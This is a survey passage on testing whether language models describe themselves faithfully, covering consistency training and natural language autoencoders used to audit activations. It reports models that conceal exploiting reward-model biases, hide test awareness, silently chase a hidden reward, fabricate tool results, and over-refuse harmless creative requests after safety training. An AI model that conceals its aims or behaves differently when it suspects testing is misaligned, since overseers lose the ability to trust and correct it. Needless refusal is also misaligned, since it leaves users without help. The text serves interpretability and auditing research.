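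Pres and colleagues describe a test that works in the opposite direction. Researchers change a fact that was decisive according to the model's reasoning, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. A model could pass this test and fail the hint test, for example if it used both the fact and the hint but mentioned only the fact.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that common faithfulness tests measure only self-consistency. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, but faithfulness depends on whether an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. A model's answers and explanations may be fully consistent even if quite different processes produce them.

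Their alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word of the input influenced the model's answer with how much it influenced the explanation. It measures influence with Shapley values, which divide responsibility for an output among the input words. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of values. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is more consistent. Suppose three words contribute 80%, 10% and 10% to a model's answer, but 10%, 10% and 80% to its explanation. The score is only 0.26, even if the explanation sounds reasonable. In one set of results for chain-of-thought explanations, the average scores of eleven models were all between −0.11 and 0.18.

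CC-SHAP gives more detail than a pass-or-fail test and doesn't need labelled data or specially edited inputs. But it too measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. The same words can influence an answer and an explanation through different processes, so a high score doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. A low score doesn't prove that it is unfaithful either, since writing a paragraph of reasons may require attention to words that aren't needed to choose an option.

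The best reply to their critique is that some tests establish a causal fact about the model. If removing a hint reliably changes the model's answer, the hint affected the answer, and an explanation that denies this is false. The reply is less convincing when an explanation passes such a test, because many internal processes could respond to the hint in the same way.

Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by changing activations. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. Pres and colleagues use the example of a model completing "Paris is the capital of". If copying an activation from "Rome is the capital of" changes the answer from France to Italy, that activation carries information about the country. Researchers can then check a model's claim about where it retrieves the country. Patching gives better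 evidence about the process than another self-description from the model, although the copied activation may put the model in a state it would never reach in normal use.

### Training models to know themselves

Several groups have trained models to describe themselves and checked the descriptions against something measurable.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They compared each prediction with the model's actual reply. To test whether a model had information about itself that an observer couldn't learn, they trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. Its predictions remained accurate after the researchers deliberately changed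 its behaviour, but the ability didn't extend to more complex tasks.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* offers another explanation for the results of comparisons of this kind. Two models with different training data or built-in tendencies may be better at predicting different behaviour, so each could predict itself best without any introspection. The strongest comparison would therefore use two nearly identical models.

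In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as flats or holidays by giving a particular weight to each attribute, such as a flat's natural light or quiet surroundings. The models could report these weights fairly accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate. The improvement carried over to other complex decisions, including ones the models hadn't learned through fine-tuning, though Plunkett and colleagues claim only that the training generalises "to at least some degree".

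In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what information an internal feature represents, what happens when researchers intervene on an activation, and how much particular words in the input affect the output. They used the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. With tens of thousands of examples, the models learned to answer new questions of these kinds.

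Li and colleagues found that training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. They attribute part of this advantage to the model's privileged access to its own internals. But their ground truth comes from interpretability methods, so if a method describes a feature wrongly, a model trained on its results will learn to repeat the mistake.

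**Stating the bias of a coin.** The *Self-CTRL* researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to simulate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. For 50 of the coins, the model also learned to state that probability. For 40 others, the researchers used consistency training, in which the model stated a probability *p* and received a score based on a sequence of its own flips with *h* heads and *t* tails:

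$$\phi = \frac{h\ln p + t\ln(1-p)}{h+t}.$$

If a sequence has 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of heads of 0.7 scores −0.61, while 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The model therefore scores highest by reporting its actual rate of heads. If its flips could change too, it could earn the maximum of 0 by always producing heads and saying so. To prevent this, the researchers also penalised the model for moving away from its original flips.

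They measured accuracy by *R*², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than stating the average for every coin. On the 40 coins, *R*² against the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten coins left out of the consistency training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on those ten, so for this purpose the model's own flips were as useful as the correct answers. But the transfer was fairly narrow, because the model had already learned to flip the ten coins and to state probabilities for 50 others.

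More recent work tests introspection by altering a model's activations and asking the model about the effect. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites Fornasiere and colleagues, who report that models can recognise noise added to their activations, and Lederman and Mahowald, who call emergent introspection "content-agnostic". A model might therefore be able to detect a change without identifying what changed.

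### Matching refusals to stated rules

Rules about refusing requests are harder to score than coins, because people can disagree about whether a reply follows a rule. For these rules, *Self-CTRL* used Llama itself as the judge and averaged its verdicts under eight different instructions, four based on ethical theories such as utilitarianism and four rejecting those theories. The verdicts should differ across instructions when a rule is vague and agree when it is precise.

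They trained the model on 756 requests, then tested it with outside models and benchmarks. One test measured how much the stated rules helped Gemini predict whether Llama would refuse 400 borderline requests:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the rule} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}.$$

A gain of 1 means the rule removes all of Gemini's errors, and a negative gain means Gemini does better without the rule.

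| Training | Refusals among requests the rule says to refuse | Gain from reading the rule | Successful attacks on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 15% |
| Description only | 92% | 0.81 | under 15% |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% |

HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model complies. Gemini correctly predicted the untrained model's behaviour 73% of the time without reading the rules, and the negative gain implies about 71% after reading them. For the model after description training, reading the rules raised Gemini's accuracy from 73% to about 95%.

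Some of this improvement came from rules that had little to do with the requests they were supposed to cover. In one example, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. Before description training, the model wrote the policy, even though its rule for requests about AI and human control limited what it would say about itself. After training, it still wrote the policy, but its new rule was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems, describe suicide methods or give instructions for physical harm. The new rule is probably true but doesn't address AI control. All eight judges approved it, although the researchers had told them to reject irrelevant rules.

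This may also help explain the 92%. When a rule lists only extreme harms, Gemini tests it with requests about extreme harms, and the model already refuses most of those. One such test asked how to engineer a deadly virus. The rule correctly predicts a refusal, but it doesn't help a user predict what the model will refuse in less obvious cases.

Behaviour training made the model much safer on HarmBench but also more cautious. It refused about 10% of harmless chat requests, up from at most 3%. In one example, it refused to write harsh comebacks for a bullied character in a story. The rules became less useful for predicting the model's behaviour, partly because Gemini could already predict what a generally cautious model would do. Gemini's accuracy without the rules rose to 78.5%.

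A control experiment raises doubts about how much the stated rules helped in behaviour training. The researchers trained another copy of the model by rewarding replies that the model endorsed when it judged them without seeing a rule. That copy was slightly better than the rule-trained one at refusing the requests it would refuse according to its rules. For Llama, a general judgment about good behaviour may have been as useful as a written rule.

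### A description that is accurate only where tested

Suppose a model outputs the self-description "A user's opinion never changes my answer." To check this, we write 300 questions about arithmetic and geography and ask each one twice, with users who suggest conflicting answers. The model gives the same answer both times for every question. If its answer changed on even 1% of such questions, we would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, so the description looks reliable.

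Suppose a model says it ignores users' opinions when answering questions, but it does so only when it is sure of the answer. When it is unsure, such as about whether a food additive is safe, its answer changes with the user's opinion 60% of the time. If one in ten real questions is like this, the model's description of itself is right 94% of the time, but it fails mainly when people most need independent advice.

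Adding 100 uncertain questions to the test reveals the difference between this description and a better one:

| Description | 300 original pairs | 100 new pairs | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A user's opinion never changes my answer" | 300 correct | 40 correct | 85% |
| "A user's opinion changes my answer when I'm unsure" | 300 correct | 60 correct | 90% |

The two descriptions get the same score on the original pairs. Description training would therefore not push the model towards the second, and behaviour training would have nothing to correct. Adding more questions about arithmetic and geography wouldn't change this.

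*Self-CTRL* also trained Qwen3-8B on the same requests as Llama. Qwen complied with nearly all of them from the start, so the judges found few conflicts between its rules and its behaviour. The data rarely tested what a rule said about refusing, so a vague rule and a specific one could get similar scores. Consistency scores rose, but the rules remained poor at predicting refusals. The paper recommends adding requests close to the boundary of each rule, but it didn't test this remedy or try requests designed to break the rules.

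### Objections and replies

Pres and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal, and the later experiments with Llama and Qwen provide evidence on some of them.

One objection is that consistency training only replaces one difficulty with another, because developers must define consistency and collect related inputs. Pres and colleagues reply that consistency is easier to judge than to produce. That is true for the coins, where a formula can score each report. With the refusal rules, the researchers found it hard to make the judges assess whether a reply followed the rule rather than whether it was good or safe. The irrelevant rules that all eight judges approved show that the problem remained.

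Another risk is that the model finds a degenerate solution, such as being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues suggest limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour, as an alternative to adding an outside reward. In early versions of *Self-CTRL*, the model came to say that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. The researchers prevented this by asking for concrete criteria for each type of request, using the jury of judges, and rewarding the model for engaging with requests that its rule didn't forbid. They had to tailor these measures to the task, which makes a general method seem less likely.

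Consistency might also make a model too rigid for tasks where the right response depends on context. Pres and colleagues accept this risk and argue that some loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if people can audit the model. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within about two percentage points of the original, but the test used only 200 questions, so chance alone could hide or create a difference of several points. Pres and colleagues also warn that training might discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words.

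People may be poor judges of consistency too. Pres and colleagues note that plausible explanations easily persuade people, so a model trained on human ratings could learn to sound consistent without being consistent. They recommend using such ratings sparingly.

Their most speculative concern is that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, since representing "what I tend to do" might be more efficient than storing thousands of separate facts about its behaviour. This could help the model recognise when developers are testing it and plan accordingly. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might simply report an intention to deceive, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more situations.

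The strength of this reply depends on how much of the model's behaviour the checks cover. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could describe its tested behaviour accurately and receive full reward. Training would never compare that description with what the model does the rest of the time, just as the arithmetic questions never showed what the other model did when it was unsure.

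Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour that is already stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied several forms of it to models deliberately given faults. The training reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other situations. But it made sycophancy worse, presumably because a sycophantic model can agree with people consistently. Africa and Mani caution that deliberately created faults may not behave like those that arise naturally. They advise developers to correct faults like sycophancy before consistency training and to check for harmful behaviour again afterwards.

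## Natural language autoencoders: explanations scored by reconstruction

Unlike a model's claims about its behaviour, a description of an activation can't be checked against a known correct answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead score a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, after using it in pre-release audits of Claude models.

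### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In an NLA, the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. The system has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study:

- The **verbaliser** takes an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation, *z*. It never sees the text that the original model was reading.
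- The **reconstructor** is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads only *z* and outputs an estimate of the activation.

If *h* is the activation, AV the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The activations and their reconstructions all have length 1, so only their directions matter. The squared error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 4 for one that points the opposite way.

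The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations, with the true activations as targets. As in the self-rewarding loop, the model that provides the score changes during training along with the model being scored.

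Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Their finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### What keeps the text readable

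Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The two models could develop a private code in which "blue blue seven" stands for a plan to end a line with "rabbit". The verbaliser could also copy out the text that produced the activation, which would help the reconstructor a lot but give a human reader no new information.

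A warm start and a Kullback–Leibler penalty, both added to the training, keep the explanations in ordinary English. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at a random point and listed the features a language model would need to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before any reinforcement learning. The penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving away from its warm-started version. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up.

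The warm start affects what the explanations claim as well as how they read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner warm-started one system on implausible claims and another on ordinary summaries. After full training, the two had almost the same FVE (0.68 and 0.70), but a language model judged only 0.7% of the first system's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the second figure from 21%. A system can therefore reconstruct well while producing mostly implausible text, although the low figures for both systems suggest that the judge was strict.

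### Case studies and steering

Most of the case studies in the original paper examine Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers checked them by other means. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such conversation, the explanations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

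In another case, the model had to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account.

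The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

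$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}}).$$

The constant α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5 when applied at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

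Adding a direction associated with "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a prompt in which the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanation so that it described a penalty for even numbers, and steering with the difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random direction did. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

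These results show that the reconstructor responds to the ordinary meaning of at least some words and that the directions it produces can influence the model. Because the researchers chose which cases to present, we can't infer from them how often an explanation is right.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic particularly wants to know when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, since it might behave better in tests than in normal use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and had a grader read the explanation for each token. They flagged a transcript if any of its 50 explanations indicated awareness of a test.

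Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%) were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards awareness of a test raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

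The percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes that it is in a test. With 50 explanations per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the explanations revealed awareness less often than the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually fell outside the relevant sentence. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

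In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from normal use, but they don't accept that the experiments show it to be a belief. An activation that represented only how artificial a prompt looked would respond to steering and to more realistic prompts in the same way as a belief would. The explanation "the model suspects a test" would then be wrong, even though the measurement changed as predicted.

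### An audit with a planted answer

A stronger test requires a model whose hidden aim the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given such an aim. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this.

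An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find out why the model behaved strangely. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the explanations described this as a known reward-model bias. Agents did no better with a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that splits an activation into a weighted sum of learned directions. Its evidence showed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

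The advantage depended on the agent's other tools. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they did well without an NLA and gained nothing from adding one. NLAs also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. The choice of layer mattered too. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor who doesn't know the model's aim wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

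It is also unclear where the verbaliser got its information. The researchers built it from the suspect model, so its parameters already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. The verbaliser may have read the secret from the activation, or the activation may only have triggered recall of information already in its parameters. Either would help an auditor, but only the first would show that the activation contained the secret. Denamganaï cites work by Millicent Li and colleagues, who found that models trained to describe activations often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's.

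### False claims and private codes

NLA explanations contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and anyone can check these claims against that text. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, an explanation named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They therefore recommend reading explanations for repeated themes and checking anything important by other means.

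They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, so they expected further training to reduce the number of false claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the reconstructor may respond to how close a claim is to the topic, in which case true claims would matter more only because they tend to be the closest. This would also explain why deleting a false claim related to the passage did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one.

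There is less evidence that the two models use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the models had been communicating through particular words or their order, these changes should have lowered it much more.

Denamganaï tested Anthropic's released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. He had a model from outside the trained pair reword each explanation, then measured how far the reconstruction moved as a percentage of how far it would move for an explanation of a different conversation. The median was 2.1%. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2%, so the reconstructor relies on word order, as any reader of English would. About 5% of the rewordings moved it by more than 25%, even though a judge thought they had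 kept the meaning, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. The rewording model is also from the Qwen family, so the test can't rule out conventions that the models share from pretraining.

Denamganaï also cites work by Audrey Anurin, who gave explanations from one model's verbaliser to another model's reconstructor. The explanations were still useful, though the swap lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This is further evidence against a fully private code, but Anurin concludes from it that the explanations are largely summaries of the text the model had just read.

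### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can do two separate jobs. Suppose an explanation is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes what it does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be missing or false without affecting the score. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

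Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a true description, but it may still be evidence for one. If activations involved in softening bad news differ from those involved in guessing social class, a reconstructor could learn the difference, and the true description would then score higher, by an amount that experiments would have to determine.

Denamganaï measured this for claims about the source text by using the reconstructor to score alternative explanations on how closely each one rebuilt the true activation. When the alternatives were explanations of other conversations, the original scored higher in all 320 comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. He then had a model change a single claim, for example from a question about trademarks to one about copyright. The original scored higher in only 60.2% of these comparisons, where chance is 50%. This result is from 35 conversations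 and one released system, and its 95% interval is 47% to 73%, so it could be due to chance.

The angles between the reconstructions and the true activations show how small the effect of a false claim is. The original explanations missed by about 22 degrees on average. The last column converts the average angles into the loss that the NLA is trained to reduce:

| Explanation | Extra error | Approximate loss |
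|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.146 |
| One claim changed to a false one | 0.06° | 0.146 |
| Light rewording with every claim kept | 1.78° | 0.170 |
| Explanation of another conversation | 23.86° | 0.61 |

By these figures, rewording a true explanation lowers the verbaliser's score about 30 times as much as making one of its claims false. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the verbaliser to get the topic right but almost none to get a single detail right.

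The 60.2% is harder to interpret than the table. Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, and many of their claims probably weren't. If an explanation wrongly mentioned trademarks in a conversation about patents, changing "trademarks" to "copyright" would replace one false claim with another, and there would be no reason to expect a better reconstruction from either. The test also measures how explanations affect reconstruction, not what a person would learn from them. Someone who reads the word "trademark" won't conclude that the conversation was about copyright.

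### Whether better reconstruction brings more false claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave the explanations to outside readers. The study first checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, with the highest rate for Qwen2.5-7B, the model in Denamganaï's study. In one example, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three wrong names, including Tracy Ellzell. The invented surname looks a little like the real one, which may have been enough to help the reconstructor.

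The explanations were informative despite their false claims. A judge that saw only the explanation identified properties such as the source's topic or tense 79–86% of the time, and picked the true continuation from ten options about 97–99% of the time.

Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked them during training. An index of confabulation rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The index averages the share of claims without support and the number of writing faults, such as repetition or unfinished sentences, each relative to its level after the warm start. If the share of unsupported claims rose by 10% and writing faults doubled, the index would rise from 1 to 1.55, mostly because of the writing. The rise in the index therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the flat rate of false claims in the original paper.

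That seems to be close to what happened. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level, while writing faults rose by 0.7 to 1.0 per explanation and ended at around 1.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the writing got worse during training, so the two studies disagree less than the correlations suggest. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated.

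The explanations also became more detailed during the same training. Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a judge which person had lent the book. Early in training, the judge gave the right answer about 2 to 3 times as much probability when shown the explanation of the right source as when shown the explanation of the other. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio rose to between 3 and 11. Part of the increase may come from the other explanation becoming more misleading. Even so, explanations can apparently carry fine details although the loss barely penalises an error in one of them.

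### The four-direction example and Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues also found a kind of information that the original reward does not capture even when the reconstructor is perfect. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. With no explanation, the reconstructor can only guess a direction. If it guesses that the activation points right, the squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, depending on the true direction, and the average is 2. Now suppose the explanation correctly states that the activation is horizontal. With the same guess, the error is 0 or 4 and the average is still 2, so the explanation gets no reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

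An explanation that narrowed the activation down to "right or up" would also rule out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor could guess the diagonal between them, with an error of about 0.59. In general, the lowest possible error after reading explanation *z* is

$$2 - 2\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] \big\rVert.$$

The reward therefore depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. This average is zero for right and left together, and it is also zero for all four directions together.

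Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor use the explanation to help remove it. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), which points right. We multiply it by 0.8, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to each coordinate, and happen to get (0.5, 0.5). This is equally close to right and up, so without an explanation the best estimate is about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. The explanation "horizontal" rules out the vertical directions, which moves the best estimate to about (0.80, 0) and reduces the error to 0.04, so it now earns a reward.

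Flow-NLA adds up this benefit over many levels of noise:

$$\text{reward} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\rVert^2\, d\lambda.$$

Here ε is the added noise, *x*<sub>λ</sub> is the noisy activation and ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the integral runs from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation. In the four-direction example, this reward is about 0.69 nats higher for "horizontal" than for an empty explanation.

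The results for the two models with a released NLA, and for a third model, Apertus, were as follows:

| Model and training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing faults per explanation | Accuracy on properties of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 92.6% | 2.45 | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 83.1% | 1.78 | 84.7% |
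| Gemma-3-12B, retrained | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, retrained | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims and clearer writing with almost no loss of information about the source, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Like the original reward, its reward is higher for any text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text is true. The four-direction example explains why the old reward misses some useful information. It does not explain why the new reward should reduce false claims, which Lek and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

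### Rewarding true claims directly

Another remedy is to check the claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score each explanation for accuracy after reading the source text and several possible continuations. They trained the NLA for 500 ordinary steps, then added this score to the reward for the last 50. The explanations became substantially more accurate and most other abilities were unaffected, but the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

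When the accuracy score was used throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid mistakes by being vague, which was easier than getting the details right. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with constant supervision described an academic event involving "Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university. The second explanation is true but much less informative. This happened even though the judge was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit.

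Bazzani and Mossing created another loophole when they gave one verbaliser the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for this NLA, so the NLA could have gotten much of its score by copying. Its results on their other tests didn't suffer noticeably, so they don't consider this a serious problem yet.

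### Activation oracles

The main supervised alternative is the activation oracle, a model that answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?" Adam Karvonen and colleagues coined the name. Researchers train these oracles on activations from conversations with a known property. For example, they might take an activation from a conversation in which an assistant is instructed to talk about quantum mechanics, and train the oracle to answer a question about the assistant's topic.

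An oracle lets researchers ask about the specific thing that interests them, but they have to think of the question first. In the Russian case, nobody would have known to ask about the user's native language. An oracle can also guess an answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle to explain a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, and it made up a reason about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

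Oracles made from trained verbalisers did better than oracles with no earlier training on activations, but more NLA training didn't reliably help. A simpler preparation, in which the model learned to reproduce the tokens before an activation, was often as good and needed less computing power.

Activation oracles can sometimes reveal more than a transcript does. Denamganaï reports that Karvonen and colleagues found the oracles could recover secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations. But he also reports that on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, tools that relied only on conversation with the model did better than tools that examined its internals, including the oracles.

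### Claims about the model rather than the text

Most of these tests of accuracy compare explanations with the source text because the model's thoughts aren't available for comparison. But auditors mainly want to know what the model is computing. The explanations in the Russian case would have done badly on Lek and colleagues' test, since nothing early in the prompt indicated that the user spoke Russian. Yet those explanations led the researchers to the faulty training data. A claim can therefore be false of the text and still describe the model correctly. An NLA that reports the text accurately might also be no more useful to an auditor than the text itself.

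Errors about the text are still a reason for doubt, because they show that the verbaliser makes specific claims without good support. Šekrst and Geld recommend publishing the rate of these errors and treating it as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's processing, which are harder to check. This is a sensible starting assumption when nobody has measured the error rate for claims about processing, though that rate could be lower.

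Bazzani and Mossing built tests that go beyond the text. In one, they asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its activations than when it read the text, so the activations apparently contained information that it couldn't report when asked. But these are still facts about the text's author, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer them far better from the text alone.

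Another test measured whether explanations reveal what caused the model's answers. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. They then asked the last question again without the mark to check whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. A judge read an explanation of the activation at the last mark and estimated whether the mark had influenced the model. The judge's estimates improved during the first 100 training steps but not after that, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study by Karvonen and others in which several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

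They had more success with fabrication. They asked Qwen3-8B to look up records with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented an answer without admitting it. Some explanations of activations from the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". Similar signs appeared in only about 1% of explanations for honest transcripts.

Longer training made some of these abilities worse. After the first 100 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for dating books and less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved without writing out its reasoning. The verbaliser has limited space, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that it drops information useful to an auditor in favour of details that help more with reconstruction.

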